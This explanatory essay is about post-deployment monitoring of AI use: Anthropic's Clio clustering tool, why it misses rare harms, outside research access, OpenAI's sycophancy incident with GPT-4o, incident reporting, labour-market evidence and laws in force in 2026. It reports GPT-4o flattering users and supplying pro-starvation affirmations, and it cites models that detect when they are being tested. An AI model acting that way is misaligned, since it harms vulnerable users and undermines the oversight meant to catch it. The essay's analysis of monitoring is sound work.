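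Suppose a nurse in Leeds asks Claude to improve her CV. Another copy of Claude later reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted help with. It is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so it might write that the user wanted help with a CV for a healthcare job. Software records simpler facts directly, such as the number of messages.

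A separate model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, which are similar for summaries with similar meanings. A standard procedure called k-means then sorts the summaries into a chosen number of clusters. It starts with one centre point for each cluster, assigns every summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The nurse's request would probably be in a cluster with other requests for help with CVs.

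Claude then reads 50 summaries from inside each cluster and 50 from just outside, so that it can name the cluster and describe what is distinctive about it. It also groups thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings. Before analysts see the results, the software discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude removes any whose description could identify a person or a small group.

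Tamkin and colleagues estimated the computing cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a million conversations would cost about $490, far less than most of the environmental monitoring that ecologists have argued about.

### What the accuracy tests measured

Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, in 15 languages. Clio sorted them into 20 categories and placed 94 per cent correctly, compared with 5 per cent expected from guessing. On a second set, which covered topics such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84 per cent. The researchers also read 200 real conversations and judged 96 per cent of Clio's summaries accurate.

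To test privacy, they used a Claude model to rate material from 5,000 real conversations. It found identifying information in about 10 per cent of the original conversations, about 1.5 per cent of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions.

Claude wrote the artificial conversations, sorted them and checked the results for private details, so the tests could have missed a weakness shared by all the copies of Claude involved. The tests are good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but they do not measure how often it would reveal a harm that nobody had described.

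### What Clio found unprompted

In September 2024, Clio identified a large cluster of requests from many different accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, found that they belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and removed them. Other clusters revealed people reselling access to Claude and a network of accounts generating sexually explicit role-play.

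Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's safety filters. The filters had flagged harmless requests, including ones for help with CVs and for the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation.

These finds resemble the unknown compound at the Rhine monitoring station, because staff came across something unusual they had not specified in advance. But most were new ways of breaking existing rules. Anthropic also ran Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer, and before the 2024 American elections. Tamkin and colleagues say the results helped the company refine its safeguards and remove accounts, but they do not name a previously unknown kind of harm in either case.

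### A harm in one conversation in 100,000

Suppose that in one conversation in 100,000, Claude persuades someone to stop taking a necessary medicine. If people have ten million conversations a day, that happens 100 times a day. A sample of a million conversations should contain about ten cases.

An analyst would see these cases only if their cluster reached a minimum size, which Tamkin and colleagues do not disclose. They also withhold the number of clusters, because it could help people work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed. Suppose the minimum is 20 conversations, each from a different account. Even if Clio grouped all the cases together in one cluster, with nothing else in it, a sample with an average of ten cases would contain 20 or more only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Anthropic would have to sample about 2.6 million conversations to have a 90 per cent chance of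 reaching 20.

Clio would more likely group the ten cases with ordinary questions about medicines. Tamkin and colleagues assume an average of 100 conversations per cluster in their cost estimate. In a cluster of that size, about five of the 50 summaries Claude reads would describe the harm, so the cluster's description might well not mention it.

Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size when it uses Clio for safety investigations, whose results only a few authorised staff can see. Those staff could therefore find smaller clusters, but only if the cases were similar enough to be grouped together. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious.

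### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with the tool: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations themselves.

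The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Early results from Oxford linked Claude's warmth to users' positive mood but do not show which caused the other. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

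Anthropic could review the studies only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and details that might help people break its rules. The researchers were free to publish unflattering results. Anthropic still chose the partners, paid for the analysis, and decided which data to release. It altered or removed less than 5 per cent of the clusters in each study, mostly to hide ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers why.

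Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes several weaknesses of the method. Staff withheld all the answers to one Oxford question because they suspected that its wording had produced misleading clusters. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is none. Running the tool twice on the same data gives different clusters. The 2024 accuracy tests covered only questions about topics, so they do not show whether Claude accurately judges users' feelings or its own behaviour. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories, not the clusters, to measure how common a harm is.

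Privacy testers at Imperial College London could not identify any users from the released data, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. This will protect privacy better but make uncommon harms harder to see.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it supplied them.

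According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results from users.

During training, software scores a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In an early assessment, the company said it thought this change and others had together weakened the main score that kept sycophancy in check, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

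Users complained soon after the release. OpenAI was monitoring their feedback and other signals, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists looking into the story had contacted him by 30 April.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. As with the petrol additive MTBE, people had the relevant knowledge but had not included it in the assessment. The company was more surprised by how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it said it had seen less of a year earlier.

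People noticed within days because the flattery was obvious and the change sudden. If the model had become slightly more agreeable with each of ten updates, users would have had less reason to complain. OpenAI's account describes how the model behaved but gives no estimate of how many people acted on its bad advice.

### Incident databases and reports of side effects

People outside the companies can collect reports of harm. Rao and colleagues list three databases: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Each uses its own definition of an incident, and workshop participants complained that the records depend heavily on news coverage. Journalists will write about a chatbot that apparently encouraged a suicide, but probably not about thousands of people each sleeping a little worse.

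Several researchers have proposed a system more like the one for medicines, in which patients and doctors report suspected side effects to a central body. Regulators then look for effects that are reported unusually often with one drug. The same method would work for chatbots. Suppose that 60 of 2,000 reports about one chatbot, or 3 per cent, involve people who stopped taking a medicine. If the share for all other chatbots is 1 per cent, the ratio is 3, which would justify an investigation.

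A high ratio does not prove that the chatbot caused the harm, because a newspaper story about one case can prompt dozens of similar reports. It also does not show how common the harm is, since nobody knows how many cases went unreported. People won't report a harm if the process takes too much effort or they do not know it exists. They also have to suspect the chatbot, which is unlikely for a slow effect such as losing a skill.

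### Young workers and remote work

Payroll records can reveal effects that no individual would report. A rejected job applicant can hardly know whether AI reduced the number of vacancies. Payroll companies keep these records to pay people, so any discovery about AI is a by-product.

In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University analysed records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They compared occupations such as software development, in which AI could do many of the tasks, with occupations in which it could do few. They found that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13 per cent relative to that of young workers in less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not show a similar fall. In an August 2026 update, the researchers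 reported no widespread displacement of workers but put the gap for young workers at 19 per cent.

A relative gap can be larger than the share of jobs lost, because it also reflects growth in the comparison group. Suppose employers had 100 young workers in each group in 2022, and later had 89 in the exposed group and 110 in the other. The exposed group would be 19 per cent smaller than the other (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81), although it had lost only 11 of its 100 jobs.

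Remote work is a rival explanation. Many jobs exposed to AI are done at a computer, so people can also do them from home. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found in 2023 that software engineers at a large company received more feedback on their code when they worked in the same building as their teammates, and that this mattered most for junior staff. If novices are harder to train remotely, employers may prefer experienced workers whether or not they use AI.

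To separate the two explanations, researchers need jobs where only one applies:

| Type of job | If AI is the cause | If remote work is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI, done remotely | Young employment falls | Young employment falls |
| Exposed to AI, done on site | Falls | Stays level |
| Little exposed, done remotely | Stays level | Falls |
| Little exposed, done on site | Stays level | Stays level |

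Only the middle two rows are informative, but they contain fewer jobs. The Krefeld researchers had a similar problem, with few places where farming had changed but the weather had not. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reported in 2025 that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole effect. The timing is also some evidence against the remote-work explanation, because working from home spread in 2020 and the decline began more than two years later. But a hiring boom in 2021 and 2022 could have hidden an earlier effect, and interest rates rose sharply just before ChatGPT appeared.

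The exposure measure estimates what AI could do in an occupation. It does not show whether a particular employer uses AI, just as the Krefeld record did not show what farmers had sprayed. Surveys can provide some of this information. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, though an employer may not know what its staff do with AI on their personal accounts. At present, AI seems a likely contributor to the gap for young workers, but how much it contributes is uncertain.

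### Where the environmental comparison breaks down

Companies often replace AI models within months, whereas Lake Mendota is still the same lake after 170 years. Each replacement interrupts the record, as a new ozone instrument does. The usual remedy is to run the old and new versions side by side, which companies already do when they try an update on some users first. For the same reason, METR's sample covered a few weeks before and after a model's release.

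AI companies also have an advantage over ecologists because they can collect an enormous number of readings in a day. Suppose the share of conversations containing flattery rises from 1 to 1.2 per cent after an update. With 100,000 conversations from before and 100,000 from after, the difference is more than four times its standard error. Sudden changes in a model's behaviour should therefore be easy to detect if someone is measuring it. But detecting slow changes in people, such as a loss of skill, takes years of records about people, however many conversations a company has.

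Baselines for those slow changes are disappearing. Studying how students write without AI was easier in 2021 than in 2026, when few students have never used it. People who still avoid AI are probably unusual in other ways, so they make a poor comparison group. Old exam scripts, school essays and payroll files may become as useful as baselines as the eggs that collectors kept.

Companies hold most of the data on how AI systems are used, just as 3M held the reference samples and toxicity studies for PFAS. Participants in the NIST workshops said that much of the relevant information was proprietary and that companies had little incentive to report incidents. Some British ozone readings also never reached the international archive, but that was accidental.

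Unlike snails, people also react to being watched. Users who think a company is analysing their conversations may move sensitive questions to another service, and the first company would then record fewer of them. The AI systems may react too. Rao and colleagues cite research in which models detected that they were being tested, so good behaviour under observation may not be typical.

A specimen bank can keep frozen fish for fifty years, but few people would want a company to keep their conversations about an illness or a divorce that long. Deleting conversations protects users' privacy but prevents researchers from going back to old conversations with new questions. The outside studies of Claude each used a fresh sample from April and May 2026, and Anthropic has not yet supported research that follows use over time. Anthropic could keep the cluster descriptions indefinitely, but they contain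 only what someone thought to ask about.

### Should known harms come first?

Some of this evidence favours targeted monitoring. OpenAI already knew about sycophancy, and a specific test before release might well have caught it without any search for the unexpected; the company has since decided to add such tests. Companies also know about other serious harms, including fraud, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of self-harm, and could measure them better. Participants in the NIST workshops said that monitoring is expensive and qualified staff are hard to find. Under those conditions, known problems would usually come first in Wintle's model for dividing a monitoring budget.

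Targeted monitoring also has difficulty with rare harms. Suppose a filter catches nine of the ten medicine cases in a million conversations but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Staff would have to find those nine among about 1,000 false alarms. The filter would still narrow the search from a million conversations to about 1,000, whereas Clio might not show the harm at all.

Part of the argument for broad monitoring is that it is cheap. Sorting a million conversations into clusters costs little, so a company need not give up many targeted tests to pay for it. But someone has to read the clusters and investigate the odd ones, and Anthropic found its pilot slow and demanding to run. OpenAI concluded that its tests would never catch everything and that some problems would first appear in real use. A sensible company would probably put most of its effort into known harms and pay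 a few people to investigate unexpected findings.

### Legal duties in 2026

Most of the duties now in force concern known kinds of harm. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. The act will also require companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. This requirement is closer to continuous monitoring, but in 2026 lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

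Since January 2026, California has required large developers of advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Another Californian law that took effect then requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A 2025 White House memorandum sets monitoring requirements for the AI that American federal agencies use.

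The GPT-4o update would probably not have counted as a reportable incident under the European or Californian rules unless someone had linked it to a death or another serious harm.
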